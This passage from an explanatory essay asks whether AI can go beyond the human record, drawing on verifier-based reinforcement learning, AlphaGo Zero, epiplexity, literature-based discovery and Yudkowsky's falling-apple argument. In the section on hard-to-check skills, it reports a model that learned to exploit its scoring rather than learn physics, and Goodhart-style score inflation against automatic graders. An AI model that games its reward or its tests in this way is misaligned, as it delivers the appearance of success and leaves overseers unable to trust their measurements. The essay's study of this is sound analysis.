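The paper's experiments add little support. In one, a scoring system had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. It was right 70 percent of the time using the human-style signal alone and 100 percent using a second signal alone, but the second signal was the answer key. In another, models trained on real human preferences had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would like better. They were right only 40 to 44 percent of the time, and adding a second signal raised this to at most 46.5 percent, still below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

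### When contradictions help

Errors also leave evidence when they contradict something. If two papers disagree, at least one of them is wrong or they studied different things, and a reasoner can look for the reason. Suppose one study of the supplement is positive and an equally good one is negative. The probability that the supplement works is then 27 percent. If the negative study was large enough to have 99 percent power, the probability is below 2 percent. The reader can work this out without a new test, knowing only the size of the studies, which papers usually state.

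The same approach works whenever the record contains some other reason to trust one side more. One method may have failed before on questions with known answers, or one paper's totals may not add up. The two sides may also turn out not to disagree. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to score how strongly papers on superconductivity support each of nine explanations. Of about 18,000 of the most cited papers, 5,446 took a position. Support differed greatly between families of materials, and different explanations rested on different kinds of experiment. These scores can show that two papers with rival explanations were about different materials. They don't show which explanation is right, because they measure what physicists have written, and only in papers selected by citation count.

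Models have not been very good at noticing contradictions. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites one study in which 25 percent of open questions turned up contradictory documents, even when the question was unambiguous, and another in which leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered too confidently. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), the models found only one of the 13 contradictions that a human evaluator had found within cancer research papers. But GPT-5 found five that the evaluator had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found three, so a person and a model can usefully check each other.

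Contradictions don't help a reasoner detect an error that every source shares or learn of results that nobody published. When two studies are equally good and the record offers no reason to prefer either, the probability stays at 27 percent until somebody runs another study. In superconductivity, some conflicting measurements may all be correct. Guo and colleagues describe experimental results that other laboratories can reproduce but that existing theories cannot reconcile.

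## Learning from trial and feedback instead of human examples

New studies are slow, but in mathematics, programming and board games, a computer can often check results itself, millions of times a day. A model trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier learns from those checks, so it can avoid many of the errors and gaps in what people have written.

### Propose, check, strengthen

Suppose a model has to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633. It writes eight attempts, each with its reasoning and an answer. A short program multiplies the two numbers in each answer and gives a score of 1 if the product is right and 0 if it isn't. Say that two of the eight attempts succeed. A common training method, GRPO, then compares each score $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ of the group and divides by the spread of the scores, $\sigma_r$:

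$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

The average here is 0.25 and the spread is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Then the model tries again, on this number or on others. If it succeeded by testing possible factors in order, it will do that more often, which also helps it factor numbers it hasn't seen.

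People supplied the number and the checking program, but they didn't have to supply the factors (89 and 97) or a worked example. The new information, which attempts were right, comes from arithmetic.

The method stops working if all eight attempts fail, because every score then equals the average of 0 and no attempt gets strengthened. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

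### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The rules of the board game Go determine who has won, so a program can verify the result without human judgment. DeepMind nevertheless started AlphaGo with imitation. It trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong human players' games, until the network predicted the human move 57 percent of the time. The network then improved by playing against versions of itself, and a second network learned to estimate from a position who would win. During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

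In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used no human games. The developers gave it the rules and a search procedure, and it began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. AlphaZero later applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

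For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. For Go, this refutes the record claim if "contains" means that somebody had written the knowledge down, though the rules had always implied the best moves.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from trial and feedback. A beginner who played only Lee Sedol would lose every game, and the results would give no sign of which moves were better. A program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it wins some games from the start, and its opponent improves as it does. A language model working on a mathematics problem far beyond its ability has no equivalent opponent to learn from.

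### Does the training add anything to a language model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a pretrained language model to solve new problems or only makes it better at producing solutions it could already find occasionally. To test this, they give the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) many tries at each problem.

If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one try, the probability of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

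$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each try, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds (pass@256) is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92 percent. Training that raises the chance per try to 50 percent makes the model far more useful, but it only raises pass@256 from 92 percent to practically 100 percent, because the base model could already usually solve the problem within 256 tries.

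*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions were clearly better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. In a training run done for the paper, single-try success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell.

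With that many tries, a model might reach some right answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. In contrast, a model trained by distillation, on a stronger model's solutions, did better than its base at every number of tries. They concluded that current reinforcement learning doesn't add new ways of reasoning, but left open whether much more of it would.

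A team at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* (2025) that longer training could make new problems solvable. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, with measures to keep it exploring, and reported that it could solve more problems than its base model. Four of them later helped to write a more sceptical paper, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which tested two versions of the ProRL model on about 3,400 questions, with thousands of tries on most questions. In one kind of puzzle, colouring the points of a network, training had raised single-try success from 12 to 96 percent, but the base and trained models both solved every puzzle when they had 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL version kept its lead up to the largest number of tries. Over all the questions, the second version solved 48 that the base model never solved,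 but failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the losses. If one of eight tries at a problem succeeds, the estimated chance per try is 1/8, and pass@256 is within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model's most common solutions more common, and rarer ones disappear. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised single-try success on two harder tests from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

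The total can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. During ordinary training, the model came to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it stopped solving a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 ended above the base model's on the harder tests. This was possible because their method gives every wrong answer a fixed penalty, which pushes the model to try something else even when nothing has worked. A refined version raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 percent on a 2025 American mathematics competition, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the gain over the base model was at most 0.4 points.

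Chance also affects these counts. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 77 percent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some "new" successes were already within its reach. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tried to correct for this with 20 published models of up to 32 billion parameters. Yang divided each model's improvement into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often, and solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight tries. The last part, minus the problems that only the base model solved, never exceeded 2.1 percentage points. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, giving the base model more tries at most of them. Only five held up as real differences in physics.

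Allowing only eight tries should have exaggerated the new abilities, so the low figure is fairly convincing. But it depends on a strict definition, because a problem counted as unsolved only if the base model had finished all eight answers. Without that condition, the second ProRL version would have gained 6.7 points on physics. That version also accounts for two of the five confirmed problems. Yang accepts that much larger training runs may give different results.

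Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve in 256 tries, trained it on the solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This looks more like the original AlphaGo, which also learned from examples before it practised, so it isn't evidence for trial and feedback alone.

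Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end. But a model can develop new internal features without becoming able to solve any new problems.

The disagreement is now mostly about how much new ability reinforcement learning adds. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes language models much more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes. It also enables them to solve a few new problems, but leaves them unable to solve some they could solve before. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), for instance, standard training made 5.4 percent of the problems newly solvable and 6.3 percent no longer solvable. All of these results come from models that are small by the standards of the leading developers, so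 they are weak evidence of what the largest training runs can do.

### A chance of one in a billion

The claim that a base model "could already" solve a problem means less as the chance of success per try shrinks. Wu and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. If the chance is one in a billion, a set of 256 tries has about a one in four million chance of including a correct solution. An even chance of success takes roughly 700 million tries, or about 1,300 years at one try per minute. If training raises the chance per try to 50 percent, it has strictly speaking only made an existing possibility more likely, but nobody would have obtained the answer from the base model.

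Training can't do this directly, because it would never see a success to strengthen. But it can practise on shorter problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It completes the proof with probability

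$$0.5^{30} \approx 10^{-9}.$$

If practice on short problems makes each step 95 percent reliable, the probability of getting all 30 steps right becomes $0.95^{30}$, or about 21 percent. The model can now produce a proof that was practically out of reach, even though it hasn't learned any new kind of step.

Yang's results are consistent with this. In a sample of physics problems that the base model solved in only a few of eight tries, all 26 steps that decided the trained model's success also appeared in the base model's attempts. The base model usually wrote the step down but failed to carry it through. A proof made entirely of familiar steps can still be new, so greater reliability alone could add to human knowledge. Reliability won't help with a proof that needs a step the model never produces, and *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is unclear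 how far reinforcement learning can teach completely new skills.

### Training on unchecked output

A model can learn from its own successful attempts, but training a new model on everything the old one writes, without a check, tends to make the new model worse. Suppose each text the old model writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a certain fact, and the new model learns only from 1,000 of these texts. The probability that none of them mentions the fact is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. The new model then can't pass the fact on, and no later generation will get it back. The new model also learns the old one's mistakes.

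A language model can degrade when it is retrained repeatedly on its own output, which researchers call model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a small model. By the ninth generation, it continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of differently coloured jackrabbits. Mixing in human text helps. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that training data written entirely by machines often does worse than a mixture that includes some human data.

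A verifier changes the result because it removes the wrong answers before the next round. Take a model that is right 40 percent of the time, with a verifier that accepts every correct answer and mistakenly accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones. The share of correct answers in the new training material is

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.05} \approx 0.93,$$

so the model learns from much better work than it usually produces. The same verifier is far less useful on hard problems. If the model is right only 1 percent of the time, just 17 percent of the accepted answers are correct, and training on them mostly teaches mistakes. A verifier therefore has to be most accurate where the model is weakest. And even a perfect one does nothing to preserve variety, since a rare but correct method can disappear in the same way as a rare fact. That is probably part of why the trained models lost problems that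 their base models could solve.

### Skills that are hard to check

No short program can check whether a negotiator should have accepted an offer or whether a research project was worth starting. Developers can have another model grade such work, but the trained model may then learn to get high grades without doing good work. Yang ran into this problem in a small experiment, where one version of the training rewarded a model for setting up physics problems correctly. The model learned to exploit the scoring, so Yang couldn't measure whether the reward had taught it any physics.

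*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that this problem will prevent AI systems from reaching general superintelligence by improving themselves inside a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed's example is a popular programming test, where the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A sealed-off system that kept improving its test scores would appear to approach superintelligence without getting much better at anything outside the data centre.

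Reed also thinks that the necessary data mostly doesn't exist. Code is an exception, because a written program is the finished work. For most other jobs, people have recorded descriptions and advice but not the work itself, step by step. Learning from those records is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess. Needing a thousand times less data doesn't help a learner if the data doesn't exist. Reed argues that simulation can't always supply it, because some of the information exists only once real customers, voters or opponents react.

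Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that today's models need too much data and transfer poorly to new tasks. Yang's experiment also showed poor transfer on a small scale. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the success rate on them from 10 to 28 percent but didn't change it on 293 others. Forethought argues that a learning algorithm can transfer even when a trained network doesn't. AlphaZero's algorithm can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. So AI systems that had become very good at AI research could invent an algorithm that learns from as little data as people do, and test it on widely varied digital tasks. If 1,000 people in each occupation then recorded their work for four months, the algorithm would have over 300 years of experience in each to learn from.

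Forethought expects a shortage of good data to slow AI self-improvement. Developers now improve their training data largely by drawing on human experts, which will no longer work once the systems are better than the experts. New techniques will also lack the millions of human explanations that help models understand current ones. But Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the rapid phase of self-improvement.

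Both sides expect a system to need real-world data before it can do most real jobs. They disagree about whether it could become a very fast learner before getting that data. Reed doubts it, arguing that nobody can tell which learning algorithm is better without testing it on a wide range of real problems. Evolution, Reed says, had such a range. Forethought draws the opposite conclusion from evolution, because human learning developed for life on the savanna and also works for string theory. That example shows that a learning algorithm can transfer very far, but it doesn't show that one developed on digital tasks would.

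Reed's argument is convincing for a system that never leaves the data centre, but much weaker for one that leaves it able to learn quickly. The recordings in Forethought's plan would help such a learner match the people it watched. To surpass them at a job where results are hard to check, it would still have to try things and see what happened. Needing ten results instead of a million is a huge advantage, but if each result takes a year, the learner may still have to wait a decade.

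## What more thinking can extract from data already collected

A learner that has to wait years for its next result can use the time to reanalyze the data it has. Two theorems from information theory limit what it can gain that way, and at first they seem to prove the record claim.

### Two theorems in favour of the record claim

Let $X$ be a fact about the world, such as whether a drug works. Let $Y$ be the data that people have collected about it, and $Z$ anything that a reasoner computes from $Y$ without looking at the world again. The data processing inequality is

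$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Here $I(X;Y)$ is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$, the average number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. If the drug has an even chance of working, there is one bit of uncertainty. A trial that reaches the right verdict 90 percent of the time removes about 0.53 bits of it. Miscopying the verdict one time in ten leaves only about 0.32 bits, and no analysis of the verdict can extract more than 0.53 bits. The same limit applies if $Y$ is the entire human record and $Z$ is everything a superintelligence writes after reading it.

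The other theorem concerns single objects, such as a text or a number. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints $x$ and stops. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A list of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program for printing it is much shorter than the list itself. For any computation $f$,

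$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short: to print $f(x)$, run the program that prints $x$ and then the program that carries out $f$. If $x$ is the human record and $f$ is an AI system, the system's output is at most as complex as the record and the system's code together, even if it thinks for a million years.

Both theorems are correct and cover every method of reasoning, so they are the strongest formal argument for the record claim. But the data processing inequality does not determine how much the record reveals about $X$. If the record holds enough evidence to settle an open question, a reasoner can settle it without violating the inequality. Both theorems also leave out how much computation the reasoning requires.

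### Factors and axioms

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second. Recovering the primes by dividing the product by one prime after another would take more than $10^{296}$ attempts. The best published methods for ordinary computers are far faster, but would still take much longer than anyone could wait.

By the standard of either theorem, the factors add practically no information to the product. The product determines the factors, so it leaves no uncertainty about them, and a short program could eventually find them by trying every possible divisor. The theorems describe a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who would know the factors on seeing the product.

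For that reasoner, the axioms of mathematics already contain every theorem. kothasuhas's *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* illustrates this with Lean, a program that checks proofs. A short program could go through every possible string of text and print each one that Lean accepts, and its output would eventually include every theorem provable in Lean. By this measure, all that mathematics contains hardly more information than the checker, and mathematicians have discovered almost nothing since the axioms were written down. Anyone who uses these theorems about information to argue that a machine can't add to human knowledge has to accept the same conclusion about mathematicians.

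### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information for reasoners with limited computing power. Suppose you want to send someone a data set in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program that predicts the data, and then whatever corrections its predictions need. A longer program costs more bits but may save on corrections. If $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that run within a time limit $T$, the best choice is

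$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\big\},$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program and the other term is the average length of the corrections. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$. It measures the structure that a reasoner can learn within the time limit. The length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, which measures what still looks random.

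A string that repeats "01" needs only a short program and no corrections. Coin flips also need only a short program ("every bit is a coin flip"), but the corrections are as long as the data. Both have low epiplexity because their programs are short. English text has more, because a long program that captures grammar and common facts greatly reduces the corrections needed.

The time limit matters most for a pseudorandom generator, a program that can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits that look like coin flips. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could find the seed, so the million bits contain only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues prove that a reasoner whose computing time grows only polynomially with the length of the data sees nearly a million random bits and almost no structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have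 not proved. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) concludes that some computable rules can't be learned from their output alone. So more thinking may not bring a realistic reasoner any closer to an answer, even when the data fully determine it.

### Three apparent paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues use the measure to explain three cases in which classical theory conflicts with experience. The best known concerns the principle that a fixed calculation can't create information. They tested it on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind, all equally short. They ran three of them for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, which makes a repeating pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly. With rule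 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they improved slowly and kept improving, so there was a lot of structure to learn, even though the program that generated the data was as short as the other two.

Rearranging old data can change what a learner gets from it, although classical theory also holds that order makes no difference to the total information. The team tested this with chess games, writing either the moves or the final board first. Working out the board from the moves is routine, but reconstructing the moves from the board is hard. Models given the board first predicted worse but showed higher epiplexity. After further training, they were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, though no better at chess puzzles.

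Predicting a record can take more skill than producing it, as the example of Brahe's journal showed. This is the remaining paradox, because on the classical view, which is close to the imitation claim, a model trained to predict data can at best match the process that produced them. In an experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a program generated sequences of symbols by looking up probabilities in a table, and the model was given the table with parts missing. The model learned to use the visible parts and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Estimating the missing parts is a simple skill, but none of the model's sources had it.

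The same team measured how much computation such inferences can take. They ran rule 30 for four steps, hid up to five of the 32 starting cells from the model, and found that the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

### Gliders and chess

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules produce blocks that stay still and "gliders" that move across the grid. A reasoner with enough computing power can predict the grid by applying the rules repeatedly, without knowing what a glider is. A reasoner with less computing power has to learn the patterns, their speeds and what happens when they collide. A description of all this is much longer than the rules.

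Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they observed it with rule 54. With more computing power, the models at first learned more structure. Beyond a certain point, a model that worked through 16 intermediate stages suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because it was just applying the rule.

A more familiar case is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program could find perfect play by checking every possible continuation, but no computer could finish the search. AlphaZero's network has tens of millions of parameters, and Finzi and colleagues argue that the information in those parameters came from computation.

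### How much more computing extracts

Measuring epiplexity exactly would mean searching through every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it from training runs. A new model's errors start high, then fall and level off. Adding up how far they exceed the final level over the whole run gives a rough estimate of how much structure the model has absorbed. kothasuhas notes that this method relies on many heuristics. Finzi and colleagues also developed a more rigorous method, which usually gives estimates several times lower but mostly ranks data sets in the same order.

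With the more rigorous method, over 99 percent of the information in a collection of small images was effectively random for the models, mainly because nobody can predict exact pixels. Text contained the most structure of the three kinds of data compared. The paper also gives a formula for much larger data sets, based on the known rates at which models improve with size and data. For a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and unlimited computing, the formula gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) of structure, around 3 percent of the total information in the text.

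The formula also implies that, while computing is scarce, the epiplexity of text grows roughly as $T^{0.19}$. Ten times as much computing therefore extracts about 55 percent more structure, and extracting twice as much structure takes nearly 40 times as much computing. The gains eventually stop at a limit that depends on the amount of data. Ten times as much text would raise that limit about fivefold.

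These figures suggest that returns diminish steeply as more work goes into a fixed body of text. But they are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because they describe how transformers learn from ordinary training, and a better learning method might extract more from the same text.

### What epiplexity leaves out

Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its value. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a great deal of structure that doesn't help with a particular task. The structure doesn't have to be true either. If thousands of papers repeat the same mistake, a model that learns the mistake will predict those papers better, so the mistake adds to the epiplexity.

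*Compositional Objectives* (2026) makes a related criticism of an approximation that other researchers have used as a training goal. It finds that this goal tends to spread a model's internal activity more evenly, and argues that extracting structure is not the same as making it useful. This criticism applies to the approximation, so it doesn't undermine the definition.

The measure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that a simulated market crisis can teach a model a lot about how crises develop, but the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse if the model also gets the simulator's code. The theory is less developed than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exist, but the guaranteed growth is only logarithmic, which they call a very modest amount. The evidence for large amounts of structure comes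 from their measurements.

Epiplexity doesn't overturn the data processing inequality. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the information that an agent's internal state carries about its environment from the structure that a learner with limited computing finds in its data. Computing can increase that structure, as it did for AlphaZero. It can also help a reasoner extract more of the information its data contains about the environment, but it can't add to that information.

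### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The human record implies things that nobody has noticed, and the classic example comes from medicine. In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes contract too strongly in the cold. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed, from reading alone, that fish oil might help. About 2,000 articles had been published on Raynaud's syndrome and 1,000 on fish oil in the diet, but the two literatures were almost entirely unconnected.

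According to *EpiphaNet*, a few reports mentioned that Raynaud's patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red blood cells. Articles on fish oil, which did not mention Raynaud's, reported that it made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (2019) adds that platelets tend to clump more in Raynaud's patients, and that fish oil reduces clumping. These facts had all been published, but nobody had published the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's.

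The articles did not show that fish oil works. Thick blood might accompany the attacks without causing them, or fish oil might change the blood too little to matter. A trial was needed to find out, and researchers at Albany Medical College ran a controlled one with 32 patients. In a 1989 letter, Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm". One trial of this size is modest evidence, given how often published findings fail to replicate, but it supports the claim that Swanson's reading had produced an idea worth testing.

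Swanson later connected magnesium with migraine, and the amino acid arginine with blood levels of somatomedin C, a growth factor. Other researchers tried to automate his method, and this work became the field of literature-based discovery. The early evidence that automation works is weak. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (2006) criticizes researchers for almost always testing their methods by finding Swanson's first results again. This is much easier when they already know the answer. In one test, *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* used only articles from before 1986, but the search started with both "Raynaud's disease" and "fish oil", so the program only had to find what connected them.

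Starting from the disease alone is much harder. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (2004) describes a program that ranked possible connections with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th when the program counted shared relationships, and 1,512th when it used a measure based on mutual information. For migraine, magnesium came 166th and 458th on the same two measures. A laboratory that worked down the better Raynaud's list would have tested over 1,000 other candidates before reaching fish oil. Some of those might have been good ideas, and the researchers point out that Swanson had not searched this way.

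These programs long predate current language models, which can follow an argument instead of only linking terms. That should help with the ranking. However, the test with simulated experts showed that models also have trouble joining facts from separate sources.

### What fixed data allows

The claim that a reasoner can learn only what the record contains is false if "contains" means that somebody has written the thing down, because no article had stated the connection between fish oil and Raynaud's. The claim is true of a reasoner that only reads if "contains" means "implies". Such a reasoner can learn anything its data imply, given enough computing power, but some answers, such as the factors of a 600-digit number, require more than anyone has.

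More thinking can't settle a question that the existing data leave open. Suppose that everything in print in 1986, weighed correctly, implied a 30 percent chance that fish oil helps Raynaud's patients. A careless reader might have estimated 5 percent or 90 percent, and thinking harder would have brought that estimate closer to 30. A perfect reader would have stayed at 30 percent until somebody ran a trial.

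## What no amount of thinking can settle

A reader who can't run a trial might still need far less data than a human scientist would. Yudkowsky makes the most extreme version of this argument in *That Alien Message*. He says that after three frames of video of a falling apple, a superintelligence might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would also be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity comes from the curvature of space and time.

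He leads up to this claim with a story. Stars start to flicker, and physicists work out that the flickers encode a picture of about 4.2 million bits from another universe. The next picture arrives ten years later. By then, two main theories remain. One is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it shows a grid of cells that change by simple rules, as in the Game of Life. The first 128 bits of the second picture refute the grid theory. After the third picture, the physicists have to make a major change to their laws of motion. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

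Yudkowsky tells the story to show how little of their data people use, but it also supports the view that some questions can't be settled without new data. People on a planet where potential Einsteins are common spend a decade thinking about the first picture, but they can't settle which theory is right until they receive 128 more bits.

### Every program as a theory

Yudkowsky's standard for what a reasoner could extract from data is Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible computer program as a theory of where the data come from. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so a 1,000-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 1,010-bit one. The reasoner runs all the programs, discards those whose output contradicts the data, and uses the rest, in proportion to their weights, to predict what comes next.

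The argument for the apple claim is that the laws of physics can be written in far fewer bits than a video contains. One commenter who defended Yudkowsky guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of code, or 8,000 bits. An uncompressed frame with a million pixels has 24 million bits. On average, a new bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so 8,000 bits could in principle be enough to single out one theory of that length.

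But the laws alone don't predict any pixels. The program must also specify a camera, the direction it points in, and a planet with apples on it. Another commenter argued that this part would be much longer than the laws, so Solomonoff induction might favour more complicated laws if they made this part shorter. The defender replied that a megabyte might be enough for this part, and that a gigabyte of video, which is over 100 times as much data as three frames, would plausibly be enough to find the laws.

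### Two apples and a breeze

The physicist who blogs as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that most of those bits are useless. He agrees that a reasoner can learn a great deal from the first few frames. Two views of a turning apple suggest a solid, three-dimensional object. Three frames can show acceleration, because they contain two changes in height to compare. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple drops about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first. But any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. After a few dozen frames, it can predict the apple's motion almost perfectly, so it learns practically nothing about gravity from the next frame, however many bits that frame contains.

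The video also lacks any control over what else affects the apple. According to Newton, two apples attract each other, and titotal calculates how strongly. For apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre from each other, the force is

$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67 \times 10^{-11} \times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-12} \text{ newtons}.$$

Dividing by the mass, a step titotal apparently forgot, gives an acceleration of about $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$ metres per second squared, more than ten times his figure. With nothing else acting on them, the apples would collide after about 30 hours rather than the five days he gives.

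The correction doesn't make the apples' attraction visible on the webcam. In ten seconds, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres, while one pixel might cover a millimetre. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple. A longer video might not average the breeze out, because air flowing around two apples could push them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in 1798, he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

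Other theories explain the falling apple just as well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as anything in it. Some commenters thought a superintelligence would easily imagine such an object. They added that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence spreads over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. titotal agreed that the law was worth considering, but asked what in three frames would show that gravity varies with distance at all. Over a one-metre fall, gravity varies by about three parts in ten million.

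The world in the video might not have gravity. The sample pictures in titotal's post were computer graphics, and a program that animates an apple only needs to make it accelerate downwards. One commenter objected that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain real apples, which depend on chemistry, and another argued that somebody intelligent must have made the pictures. A reasoner could then try to work out which laws of physics allow intelligent beings to exist. With unlimited computing power this might narrow down the laws considerably, but most of the reasoning would not depend on the apple.

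Light may offer a better route to relativity than falling does. Shadows, colours and refraction in drops of water might suggest a theory of electromagnetism, and relativity is a natural next step. But a webcam records only three numbers per pixel, from red, green and blue filters, which titotal considers too few to reconstruct a spectrum. When a commenter pointed out that astronomers have learned what stars are made of from faint light, titotal replied that they relied on a large body of experiments done on Earth.

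### Thinking of a theory and having reason to believe it

Much of this dispute is about what it means to consider a theory. Solomonoff induction includes every computable theory before the first frame arrives, so general relativity is already under consideration, along with a huge number of wrong theories of the same length. A mathematician who enjoys curved spaces could also write down Einstein's equations without seeing an apple. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would also give the reasoner grounds to believe the theory.

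They would do so only where the theory predicted the frames better than its rivals did. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory changes Newton's prediction for a falling object by at most about one part in a billion, or a nanometre over a one-metre fall. An ordinary webcam can't detect a difference that small. If a reasoner thought Newton's theory 1,000 times as likely as Einstein's before watching the video, it should still think so afterwards. Yudkowsky accepts the principle, since he says a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

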